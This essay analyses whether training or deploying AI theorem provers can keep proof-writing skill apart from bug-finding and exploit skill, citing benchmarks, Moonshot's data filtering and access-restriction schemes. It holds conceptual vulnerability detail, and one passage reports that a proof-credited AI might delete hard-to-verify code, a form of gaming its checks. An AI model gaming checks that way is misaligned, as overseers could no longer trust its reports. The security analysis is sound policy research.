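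In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude Mythos directly on cyberattacks. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Attacks suit this method very well because there is a huge amount of open-source software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. Anthropic already had the necessary sandboxes from its coding work. Millidge also notes that the model's gains were enormous in cyber tests, good in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. In Millidge's experience, a spike like that usually comes from targeted training. Millidge calls the argument highly speculative and claims no inside information.

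Proofs also suit reinforcement learning, because a proof checker can grade every attempt. So if Millidge is right, a company could train a prover this way, leave out the attack tasks, and avoid the spike in hacking ability. But Millidge also thinks Mythos Preview's coding skill helped it start learning to hack. A model has to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it, and one that couldn't handle code would never find a working attack by chance. A strong prover might therefore need only a modest amount of attack training to become dangerous.

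Some later evidence fits Millidge's account. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through training, was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. A good part of the skill must therefore have developed late in training, when companies do most of their reinforcement learning. This doesn't show what the late training contained.

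The two explanations may also conflict less than they seem to. A company can truthfully say it never set out to train a model to hack, even if its general mix of coding tasks includes some security problems. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found something like this when it investigated its own model's growing skill at attacks.

### What proof benchmarks measure

The best published comparison of models at proving things about real systems is probably that of Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*. It has 849 tasks from eight Rust projects, including operating systems and storage systems, that people had already verified with Verus. Each task gives the model some code and its specification, which averages 498 lines, and asks for the missing proof. With a general-purpose coding agent, the models completed these shares of the tasks:

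| Model | Proofs completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.70 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 |
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 |

Memorization probably doesn't explain the high scores. One of the operating systems was not yet public when the models were trained, and Opus 4.5 still completed 93% of the tasks from that system. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also shared few lines with the human-written ones.

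Much of the success came from trial and error. Sonnet 4.5 got the proof right on its first attempt in only 3% of tasks. In the rest, it ran Verus, read the error messages and tried again. On the hardest project, it ran Verus an average of 13.6 times per task, while o4-mini ran it 2.6 times before stopping.

In VCoT-Bench, which Xie and Wang built from detailed Verus proofs, models must restore some or all of a proof's missing steps without running the verifier. Sonnet 4.5 was the best of ten models when a tenth of the blocks were missing, with a score of 72%, but it scored 17% when all of them were missing. This is harder than proving a program correct, because models must supply many steps that Verus could fill in by itself. Still, the contrast with VeruSAGE-Bench suggests that much of Sonnet 4.5's success there came from working persistently with a tool.

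Exploit writing rewards the same patience, as noted earlier, so persistence alone may account for some of the rise in both kinds of score.

The hardest proofs also require a model to invent strong invariants, which is not necessary for finding bugs. Yang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 could not do this reliably. Opus 4.5 was much better, but when the researchers removed human experts' lemmas, it completed only 41% of the affected tasks in the hardest project, at $96 each.

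VeruSAGE-Bench also contains no faulty programs, because people had already proved every function correct. Like the Signal proof, a high score on it is therefore poor evidence that a model can find bugs.

### Models with scores on both sides

Very few models have published scores for both proofs and attacks. These three have at least one of each, if we count Anthropic's test of blind code review on 21 logic bugs and the benchmark of 41 bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, both described earlier:

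| Model | VeruSAGE-Bench | VCoT-Bench, invariants missing | Logic bugs found | V8 bugs triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 69% | 1 of 21 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | – | 5 of 21 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 62% | – | 23 of 41 |

Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 took the same pair of tests, which is too few models for a meaningful correlation, since a straight line fits any two points. The tests also differ too much to conclude that Sonnet 4.5 was good at writing proofs but terrible at finding bugs. Only the proof tasks came with a specification, and this difference matters a great deal, because Mythos 5 did far better on the blind review when it was told which rule to check.

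Epoch AI's cyber index covers many more models, but most of its benchmarks measure skill at exploiting vulnerabilities. So even if every model on the index also had a proof score, we would learn little about bug finding by comparing the two scores.

More data would help less than one might hope. Suppose that a model's scores depend on its general ability G and on a more specific skill S, such as seeing how a program can go wrong:

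proof score = aG + bS + other factors

attack score = cG + dS + other factors.

If G, S and the other factors all vary independently from one model to the next, the covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

ac × Var(G) + bd × Var(S).

The first term is positive whenever general ability helps with both tasks. The scores will therefore be correlated even if the second term is zero and the two tasks share no specific skill.

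A table from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how misleading this can be. It gives seven older models' scores on several benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Across the seven models, the correlation between Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, works out at 0.74. This is weak evidence that hacking and software engineering are closely related, because Cybench's correlation with a set of competition mathematics problems is 0.78, and no one would expect mathematics to be closer to hacking than programming is. Adjusting for the mathematics scores reduces the correlation between hacking and software engineering to about 0.5, which we can't distinguish from zero with only seven models.

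Verifying software and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities probably do share some specific skill, though. One example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found. Carlini and colleagues explain that the crash needs a network message containing a position that comes before one point in the data and after a later point. A position can pass both comparisons, although this looks impossible, because positions are numbers that wrap round and OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign.

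Suppose the numbers are 8-bit, so that signed differences run from −128 to 127, the two points are 10 and 20, and the attacker sends 140. The difference 140 − 10 is 130, which wraps round to −126, so 140 seems to come before 10. But 140 − 20 is 120, which is positive, so 140 also seems to come after 20. Someone trying to prove that the crash can't happen would fail because they couldn't rule out such a number, and an attacker has to find the same number and send it.

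In this case, S affects both scores in the formula. We can't tell from the correlation between the scores how common such cases are, so we need to know what happens when a company changes the training.

### Holding back Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

While training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to lower the model's cyber ability without lowering its other abilities. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

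The results are roughly what we would expect if the effort had succeeded. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Opus 4.7 was generally more capable than Opus 4.6 but similar in cyber ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that it scored 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents, compared with 57.1% for Opus 4.6. So a model's cyber ability can stay about the same while its other abilities improve.

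We can't tell how much Anthropic's efforts contributed to this without comparing Opus 4.7 to a version trained without them. Opus 4.7 also tends to give up early on ExploitGym, so it's not certain what changed. The model may still have the skill, and a persistent user might get it to continue.

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from it, as it had with Opus 4.8, according to Quartz (2026). Its cyber ability still rose. In Anthropic's tests on OSS-Fuzz projects, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 found them 80% of the time. But Opus 5 completed only four of the exploit challenges, while Mythos 5 completed 13. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as the intended result of avoiding training on offensive tasks.

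The gap in exploits is probably real, although the numbers are small. If the two models were equally good and had the same number of tries, they would split 17 successes at least this unevenly about one time in 20. The missing training is less clearly the cause. Opus 5 is a cheaper model from a different line, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes its difficulty in combining exploits only partly to Anthropic's avoiding that training. Long chains of exploits may be hard for a smaller model for the same reason that other very long tasks are.

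Opus 4.8 shows a similar gap on whole attacks. The scores Epoch AI collected include results from a private benchmark by the security company Irregular that requires models to complete an attack from beginning to end. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Withholding attack training may have kept Opus 4.8 behind, but the model could still complete some attacks.

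The results for Opus 5 are mostly encouraging for anyone who wants a safe prover. If withholding attack training mainly lowers skill at exploitation, it lowers the skill a prover needs least. But the results also suggest that withholding this training won't prevent a strong coding model from finding vulnerabilities.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot compared versions of the same model with and without the security material, a comparison that Anthropic's announcements leave out. It had a strong reason to care about the result because it planned to publish the model's weights, which it couldn't recall once people had downloaded them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to limit the model's hacking ability with growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse.

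Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general data the model was trained on before reinforcement learning, and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. For the public version, it removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

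Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
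|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The further training raised the score by 57.2 points. Removing the security material lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain, which doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still far better at writing exploits than Kimi K3.

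All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18), so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the security material removed, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much through luck. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is too large to explain by luck. The comparison is therefore good evidence that most of the new skill didn't depend on the security material, but very weak evidence about how much the removal achieved.

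This supports Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview more than Millidge's, since general training seems to have produced most of the improvement in exploits. But it also supports Millidge's prediction that existing open-weight models would reach Mythos Preview's level within about a year with the right further training. Millidge reasoned that the size of the base model was not what held them back. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base model as Kimi K3, but further training alone let it complete most of the tasks, while Kimi K3 completed a third.

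It is unclear whether the released model has reached Mythos Preview's level, because Moonshot's test seems fairly easy. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it could not use any of the 41 V8 bugs to run its own code. The most capable models did so with 20 on average. The model they tested had solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but none of the browser tasks at the same standard, so a score of 81% on Moonshot's test does not mean that the released model can usually break into a browser.

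The removal may have had a limited effect for at least two reasons. Kimi K3's own training may have included plenty of security material, and Moonshot removed such material only from the training that followed. The remaining coding tasks also teach a model to read unfamiliar code, use a debugger and keep trying, all of which an exploit writer needs. A model trained from the start without security material might show which reason matters more.

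Kimi K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. To tell whether removing the security material weakened its programming, and by how much, we would need the score of the version trained with that material. If that version had scored 75%, for example, the removal would have caused a large drop.

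Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of skills developing unequally. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects its weak exploit results with US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot trained it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. A model trained on another model's answers will mostly pick up the skills that appear in those answers. If the answers contain many programs and few exploits, the model could become a good programmer without becoming an equally good attacker.

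### Filtering, unlearning and training on proofs

Moonshot's method is a form of data filtering, which removes unwanted material before a model trains on it. Deciding what to remove is difficult. A guide to escaping a browser's sandbox is easy to classify, but a note explaining that len + 8 can overflow is not, because it might come from an attacker's blog, a programmer's bug fix or a comment in a proof. A filter that removed every such note would also remove information about machine arithmetic that a prover needs.

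This suggests aiming the filter at material that only an exploit writer needs, such as how to arrange a program's memory before triggering a bug. Proofs of ordinary code rarely involve that. A model trained with this filter could still find the bug, which is consistent with what happened to Opus 5.

Unlearning starts with a finished model instead. The developer trains it to do worse on selected material while keeping its performance on everything else. The developer faces the same problem of selecting the material, and the model may only have learned not to show the skill. A good way to check is to train it on a few examples of the forbidden task. If its performance recovers, it had lost very little of the skill.

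Filtering needs this check too, especially for open-weight models. Anyone with the money can train Kimi K3.1 Pro on the attack exercises that Moonshot removed. If Millidge is right that strong coding skill makes such training easy, removing them may delay a capable attacker by no more than one training run.

The reverse test would be to train a model on proofs and see whether it gets better at finding bugs. The project mentioned earlier that trained a model on symbolic execution traces came close to this, but its developers withheld the model, so other researchers can't run the test on it.

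The result would probably depend on which proofs the model practised on. Tasks like those in VeruSAGE-Bench reward a model only for proving correct code, so it could do well by assuming the code is always right. Tasks that mix correct and faulty code would reward it for noticing when a proof is impossible and saying why, which is bug finding. Training on mixed code would make a more useful verifier, because real code has bugs. Training only on correct code would give the model less practice at finding vulnerabilities, and it might be enough for a project where people have already tested the code thoroughly.

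### An experiment that could settle it

The most informative experiment would vary both kinds of training at once. Researchers would take one base model and train four copies of it:

| | Without attack material | With attack material |
|---|---|---|
| Without proof training | the plain model | the attacker |
| With proof training | the prover | the all-rounder |

Each copy would get the same total amount of training, with ordinary code making up the difference, so that none does better just because it trained longer.

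All four would then work on the same functions. Each function would come in two versions, one with a real vulnerability and one with the fix, along with a written specification. The models would have four tasks:

1. Prove that the fixed version meets the specification.
2. Take a version without being told which it is, and either prove it correct or give an input that makes it fail.
3. Find the vulnerability in the faulty version without seeing the specification.
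4. Turn an input that triggers the vulnerability into a working exploit.

The main weakness of the current evidence is that it compares proofs about Rust storage systems with attacks on browsers. Using the same code for every task removes this weakness. The functions should also be ones whose vulnerabilities someone has already exploited, since otherwise a model might fail to write an exploit only because none exists.

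If the all-rounder completes more proofs than the prover, then models learn something from attack material that helps with verification, and leaving it out makes them worse at proofs. If the two complete equally many, leaving it out does little harm. Comparing the prover with the plain model would show how proof training affects offensive skill. I wouldn't rely on a guess from the evidence so far, but the example of Opus 5 makes it plausible that the prover would be clearly better than the plain model at finding vulnerabilities and only slightly better at exploiting them.

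The test would have to be much larger than Moonshot's appears to be. With 21 tasks and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 30 percentage points, and with 500 tasks it is about six. The researchers should also train each copy more than once, because two models trained the same way can still differ by chance.

They would need a fairly strong base model as well. Experiments on small models take little compute, but a small model can't write a browser exploit with or without attack material. It would score zero in all four cases, and someone could mistake that for proof that verification training is harmless.

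Moonshot already has rough equivalents of two of the four models: the released Kimi K3.1 Pro and the version trained with the security material. Without training anything new, it could run both on VeruSAGE-Bench to test whether removing the security material damaged the model's ability to write proofs. The benchmark has 849 tasks, so a difference of more than about four points would probably be real.

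The last step would be to give the plain model and the prover the same short course in writing exploits. If the prover improved much faster, proof training would have taught it most of what an attacker needs, even if its exploit score had been low before the course. A company can prevent outsiders from giving its model that course only if it keeps the weights private, so for an open-weight prover, the score after the course matters more than the score before it.

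## Can the system around a model keep the skills apart?

A company that keeps its model's weights private can leave the attacking skill in the model and try to stop anyone from using it. The company can give the model only logical goals to prove, have it write new programs instead of examining old ones, or restrict what the model returns and to whom. Anyone who stole the weights would still get all of the skill.

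### A prover that sees only logical goals

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a system that comes close to the idea of a narrow prover. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that proves software correct, and they applied the system to cryptographic code written in Rust. It has four stages:

1. Software tools (Charon and Aeneas, or an alternative called Hax) translate the Rust code into Lean. Each arithmetic operation that might overflow becomes a step that either gives a value or fails.
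2. People write a specification, or take one from a library of formal cryptography.
3. People and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, prove that the translated code meets the specification.
4. Lean's proof checker checks every proof, whoever wrote it.

One of the functions comes from Plonky3, a toolkit for building cryptographic proof systems. Plonky3 repeatedly shrinks a problem whose size is a power of two, and the function calculates how much to reduce the exponent in each round. Suppose the current size is 2^10, the final size is 2^2, more data joins at size 2^7, and no round may reduce the exponent by more than 4. The exponent must fall by 8 to reach the final size and by 3 to reach the size where more data joins. The function returns 3, the smallest of 8, 3 and 4, so this round shrinks the problem to 2^7.

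The team stated six theorems about this function, and Aleph proved two of them in February 2026. One is that the result never exceeds the maximum, which is 4 in the example. Aleph split the proof into small lemmas, such as one showing that "a if a is less than b, otherwise b" is never more than b. It also identified an assumption people had supplied that the proof didn't need. The other theorem is that the result never overshoots the final size, but the Lean version covers only the case where no more data joins.

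Both theorems apply only when the function returns a value, so a function that always failed would satisfy them. Aleph's task was to prove the theorems as written, which did not require it to flag this gap.

The other four theorems remained unproved in the version that Hax translated. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists all six as proved in the version that Aeneas translated, which suggests that the four were unfinished rather than false. The pipeline paper doesn't credit any particular theorem to Aristotle. Klaus and her co-authors acknowledge that two theorems and some informal experiments are a small sample.

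In that sample, the provers were good at splitting a proof into cases, simple arithmetic and routine simplification. People still had to find the loop invariants and choose the assumptions about outside code. They also had to do some of the algebra. For example, any polynomial f splits into its even and odd powers, f(x) = E(x²) + x·O(x²), and one step in Plonky3 combines the two parts into E(x²) + β·O(x²) for a given number β. The Rust code gets this from two values of f:

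(f(x) + f(−x) + β × (f(x) − f(−x)) / x) / 2.

The sum of the two values is 2E(x²) and their difference is 2x·O(x²), so the formula is right. This proof takes one line on paper. In Lean, someone had to connect 13 separate 64-bit operations to the library's definition of folding, and no existing lemma established that connection without human direction.

These are strong mathematical provers. Aristotle's developers report that it reached a gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aleph's developers report that it solved 99.4% of a set of problems from a university mathematics contest. Being good at contest mathematics evidently did not make them good at finding invariants for real code, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a prover with a narrow range of abilities.

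### What the narrow prover could still find

Klaus and colleagues don't report any goal that a prover refuted or any bug in the Rust code. This is weak evidence about whether such a prover can find bugs, because the functions were small and presumably written with care.

Suppose the function's last line returned the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. If the current exponent is 10, the final exponent is 2, no more data joins and the maximum is 4, the function would return 8, and the theorem about the maximum would be false. A prover that can disprove goals would return those values. The same values would also make the Rust function go wrong, and the prover could find them without knowing any Rust.

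So hiding the source code does not hide the bug. This pipeline also does little to hide the program, because each goal contains the whole translated function, including its name. Runtime Verification describes the translated code as recognisably the same function. A goal like "if 0 ≤ i < n, then i < 64" from the copying loop reveals much less.

Aleph is a layer of software that plans a proof, tries the parts and revises the plan. It can run on different underlying models, which aren't necessarily narrow. If the underlying model is a general one that can write exploits, it keeps that ability while running in Aleph, though the pipeline doesn't use it.

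The design does leave out some things an attacker needs. The goals don't show whether an outsider can reach the bad values or what they would gain by doing so. They also leave out memory errors, because the pipeline handles only safe Rust and relies on the compiler for memory safety. Many of the exploits described earlier depend on corrupting memory, so a prover that worked only on these goals would get no practice with the bugs that make those exploits possible. The same wouldn't be true for C, where the goals would have to describe memory in detail.

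The stages before the proof still require a broad understanding of code. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether memory allocation can fail, which operations happen in a single step, and whether a function that the queue calls can call the queue again. An attacker would ask the same questions. Someone also has to rewrite code that the translation tools can't handle, as Runtime Verification did with one Plonky3 function, and make sure the new version behaves like the old one.

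If people write the specifications and invariants, the skills stay fairly separate, but progress is slow. Runtime Verification says a typical pilot project takes two engineers four to eight weeks, and that a client's first project usually covers a single function or small module. DeepMind's proof about Signal, which was far larger, also relied on people working with the agents. A company in a hurry would have a general AI write the specifications and invariants, and that AI would need much of the understanding that the narrow prover was supposed to do without.

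### Writing the code and the proof together

An AI can also write a new program and prove it correct as it goes. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer proved AI code to code people wrote by hand. *New open tool* introduces lemmafit, which makes Claude work this way. Claude first plans the program. Then lemmafit has it write the program's logic in a language designed for verification, and guides it through the proofs and any repairs. The user interface calls the finished logic rather than duplicating it.

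When such a proof fails, the bug is still in a draft. Suppose an AI writes the server's length check and makes the mistake discussed earlier, adding 8 before it checks the total. The solver returns 65,528 as a counterexample, the AI corrects the check, and nobody ever runs the faulty version. The AI has found a bug as a bug hunter would, but no running server contains it. If the same check were in a popular library, an attacker could use that number against every machine that used the library until the machine's owner installed a fix.

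This design leaves both skills in the model and keeps the bug-finding skill away from other people's software. It works only if the model writes the code itself. If users can paste in a function and call it a first draft, they can use the model to find vulnerabilities in it. Even a service that refuses pasted code could expose a flaw in a published design. A user could describe the Needham-Schroeder protocol as the plan for a new program, and the failed proof might lead to Lowe's attack. But the service would not expose coding mistakes in other people's versions of the protocol, because it would check only the code it wrote.

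In the tests Tegmark reported, AI produced both code and proof for most tasks in Dafny but only about a quarter of those in Lean. Newer models probably do better, given how quickly AI has improved at other proof tasks.

Those rates are for proving that code meets a specification, but the specification may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The agent got 89.5% of its statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Another study they cite found that AI-written specifications for Verus sometimes accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and that AI judges missed a quarter of such failures. These mistakes are harder to catch in new code because there may be nothing to compare it with, whereas the liblzma team could test its model against a decoder that people had used for years.

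Writing new code that is proved correct also doesn't make software already in use safer, unless the new code replaces it. To verify old code, someone has to run a prover on a program that other people depend on.

### What "not proved" gives away

If a service accepts existing code and answers only "proved" or "not proved", even one answer per function is useful to an attacker. An attacker who is allowed to ask many questions about one program can sometimes use the answers to find an input that crashes it, as the oracle example showed.

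Take a program with 1,000 functions, of which 20 have a vulnerability. Someone who picks a function at random has a 2% chance of picking a faulty one. Now suppose that the prover never proves a faulty function safe and succeeds on 90% of the 980 safe ones. That leaves 98 safe functions and 20 faulty ones unproved, so about 17% of the unproved functions are faulty. The hint depends heavily on the strength of the prover:

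| Safe functions it can prove | Functions left unproved | Share of those that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 510 | 4% |
| 90% | 118 | 17% |
| 99% | 30 | 67% |

With a weak prover, false alarms hide most of the faulty functions. A better prover raises fewer false alarms, so a service that is fairly safe to offer today could later help attackers find the faulty functions, even if its rules stay the same.

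A verdict can also mislead, because it depends on what the service tried to prove. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the Anthropic and Theorem project for reusing fuzzing harnesses as specifications. Its example is a small library that lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. The library tracks the current position, but it limits each read to the total length of the data instead of the length remaining. The fuzzing harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, so it never crashes, and a prover can show this for every input up to 64 MB. But if the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at position 40 and goes 16 bytes past the end.

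An attacker who skipped this library because someone had "proved" it safe would miss a real bug, but users who trusted that supposed proof would be worse off.

It is just as easy to make a harness too permissive. A harness that calls the functions in random order will soon try to read from a stream it never opened. The program then crashes and the theorem is false, but the library may be fine, because the harness broke the rules for using it. Lim and colleagues therefore propose harnesses that allow every legal order of calls and no others. They have built such harnesses for 29 libraries and published them as challenges for AI provers. These theorems are harder to prove because the prover has to handle call sequences of any length. If provers succeed, users will learn much more about a library from a verdict, and attackers will learn more too.

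### Fixes reveal bugs as well

The bigger problem with a yes-or-no service is that it doesn't help developers much. A maintainer who learns only that a function is "not proved" has to find out why, and if the prover is only moderately strong, there will usually be nothing wrong with the code.

The service could repair the code and return the repaired version with its proof. Claude did something like this in the Anthropic and Theorem project. When it found a real bug, it patched the library, and the system generated a new theorem about the patched program for Claude to prove. An AI that gets credit for finished proofs might delete code that is hard to verify, so the developers penalized and audited patches. They also gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects.

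For the length check, such a proof would show that the old and new versions behave differently only when the length is between 65,528 and 65,535. A maintainer wants to know this before accepting a patch, because it means ordinary messages will work as before. An attacker could also learn from it exactly what to send to a server that still runs the old version. Even without the proof, an attacker can compare the two versions and see what changed.

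Exploits are easier to withhold than bugs, because a maintainer can fix a bug and verify the fix without an exploit. A service that refused to write exploits would remain nearly as useful for verification, though defenders who need exploits to decide which bugs to fix first would have to go elsewhere. Rules about output can separate proofs from exploits fairly well, but withholding bugs as well would make the service much less useful.

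Anthropic's choice of what to publish fits this reasoning. EconoTimes reports that the company is releasing proofs for targets that needed no code changes, specifications for targets Claude could not prove, and some of the components that the proofs rely on. EconoTimes gives no reason, but a likely one is to protect users who have not yet installed the patches. A proof about patched code comes with the patch, which could reveal the bug, while a proof about unchanged code reveals no crash because the code has none within the limits of the theorem.

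If the full list of 239 entry points is public, the selection still reveals which ones needed changes, because anyone can remove those with published proofs. Each specification without a proof also shows that a very strong prover did not prove it. That may be a weak hint of a bug, since a target without bugs can still be too large or take too much compute to prove, and these specifications follow mechanically from harnesses that anyone could already read.

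### Choosing who may ask

The same answer helps a maintainer and an attacker, so the service may have to consider who is asking. A request like "Prove that this function never writes past its buffer" is reasonable from anyone, and it doesn't show what the person will do if the proof fails.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from the start. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to the model so they could find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became widely available. One reason for caution is that users need little expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities with the model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit the next morning.

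Anthropic makes exceptions to the usual restrictions on its other models. The Next Web reports that the company's Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals use Claude without guardrails for legitimate work such as vulnerability research and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved defenders.

A company can also run the model itself and share only the results. In October 2026, Anthropic began offering a free vulnerability scanner for open-source software (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*). Such a service could publish proofs but send counterexamples only to a project's maintainers. It would have to check more than who controls a repository, because an attacker can copy a public library into a new repository and claim to maintain it.

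The rules could then get stricter from one stage to the next. Anyone could ask for a proof about code the model has just written, maintainers could also get counterexamples for their own projects, and only vetted researchers could get exploits. These rules would fit the evidence on training, which suggests that exploitation is easier to hold back than bug finding. They would still fail if an attacker stole an approved user's account.

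None of these rules applies to an open-weight model. Moonshot tried to remove the skill through training, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is still a much better exploit writer than its predecessor. Restricted access therefore delays attackers only until open-weight models catch up, and the value of that delay depends on how much software defenders can repair before then.

### The repairs so far

Project Glasswing's record suggests that fixing vulnerabilities takes much longer than finding them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in early September, five months after the project's launch. Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings. Of these, 2,096 had been reported to maintainers and were awaiting fixes, 202 had fixes, and 245 had been withdrawn.

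By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, which left 4,458 without a known patch. If the two sets of figures are comparable, maintainers fixed about 430 vulnerabilities in two months. At that rate, they would need more than a year and a half to fix the rest, even if Anthropic disclosed no more. The real number of patches is probably higher, because maintainers don't always announce them and Anthropic updated the ledger irregularly.

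A patch also has to reach users. Some hospitals and factories can't update a machine until a regulator or manufacturer approves the change. Publishing a fix can put them at greater risk in the meantime, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it corrects.

### Who gains from a shared skill

Many advocates of verification would say that separating the skills is the wrong goal. Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, makes this case in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming, because attackers can use the same kind of model and need only one bug, while Mozilla has to find them all. A proof ends this competition to find bugs for the property it covers. Once someone has proved that a component never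 writes outside its memory, attackers gain nothing by getting better at looking for such writes.

Anthropic similarly argues that standard defenses are no longer enough and that people need ways to prove code free of bugs. If this is right, it helps if a prover is also good at finding bugs, because it can then find a bug, repair it and prove the repair correct in one run, as Claude did with the OSS-Fuzz libraries. A prover without that skill would get stuck at the bug and leave it for someone else to find, possibly an attacker.

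I think this argument is sound for verified code, with two qualifications. A proof covers one version of a program, so developers have to repeat or repair it whenever the code changes. And a proof rules out a class of bugs only for the uses it covers, as the example of the two reads shows.

Critics of the argument point out how little software anyone has verified. Manual verification is slow even for the Rust standard library, which has expert maintainers and a public verification contest. In the contest's first year, volunteers and researchers wrote 725 harnesses for the model checker Kani and more than 50 proofs in VeriFast. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the number of contracts grew little after about October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library's tens of thousands of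 functions.

Automation changed that. A tool from Amazon's Kani team now generates harnesses without any changes to the source code, which the Rust Foundation describes as an order-of-magnitude jump. Anthropic and Theorem likewise needed only a few weeks for their 239 entry points. So the critics may be wrong to expect verification to stay as slow as it was for seL4. But their argument doesn't depend on that, because an attacker can use a newly found bug in hours, and maintainers have taken months to fix thousands of bugs they already know about.

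The case for separation is therefore strongest now, while most software is unverified and private models are more capable than those anyone can download. It weakens as proofs spread to the most important code. Restrictions that also slow down the people writing those proofs would remain necessary for longer.
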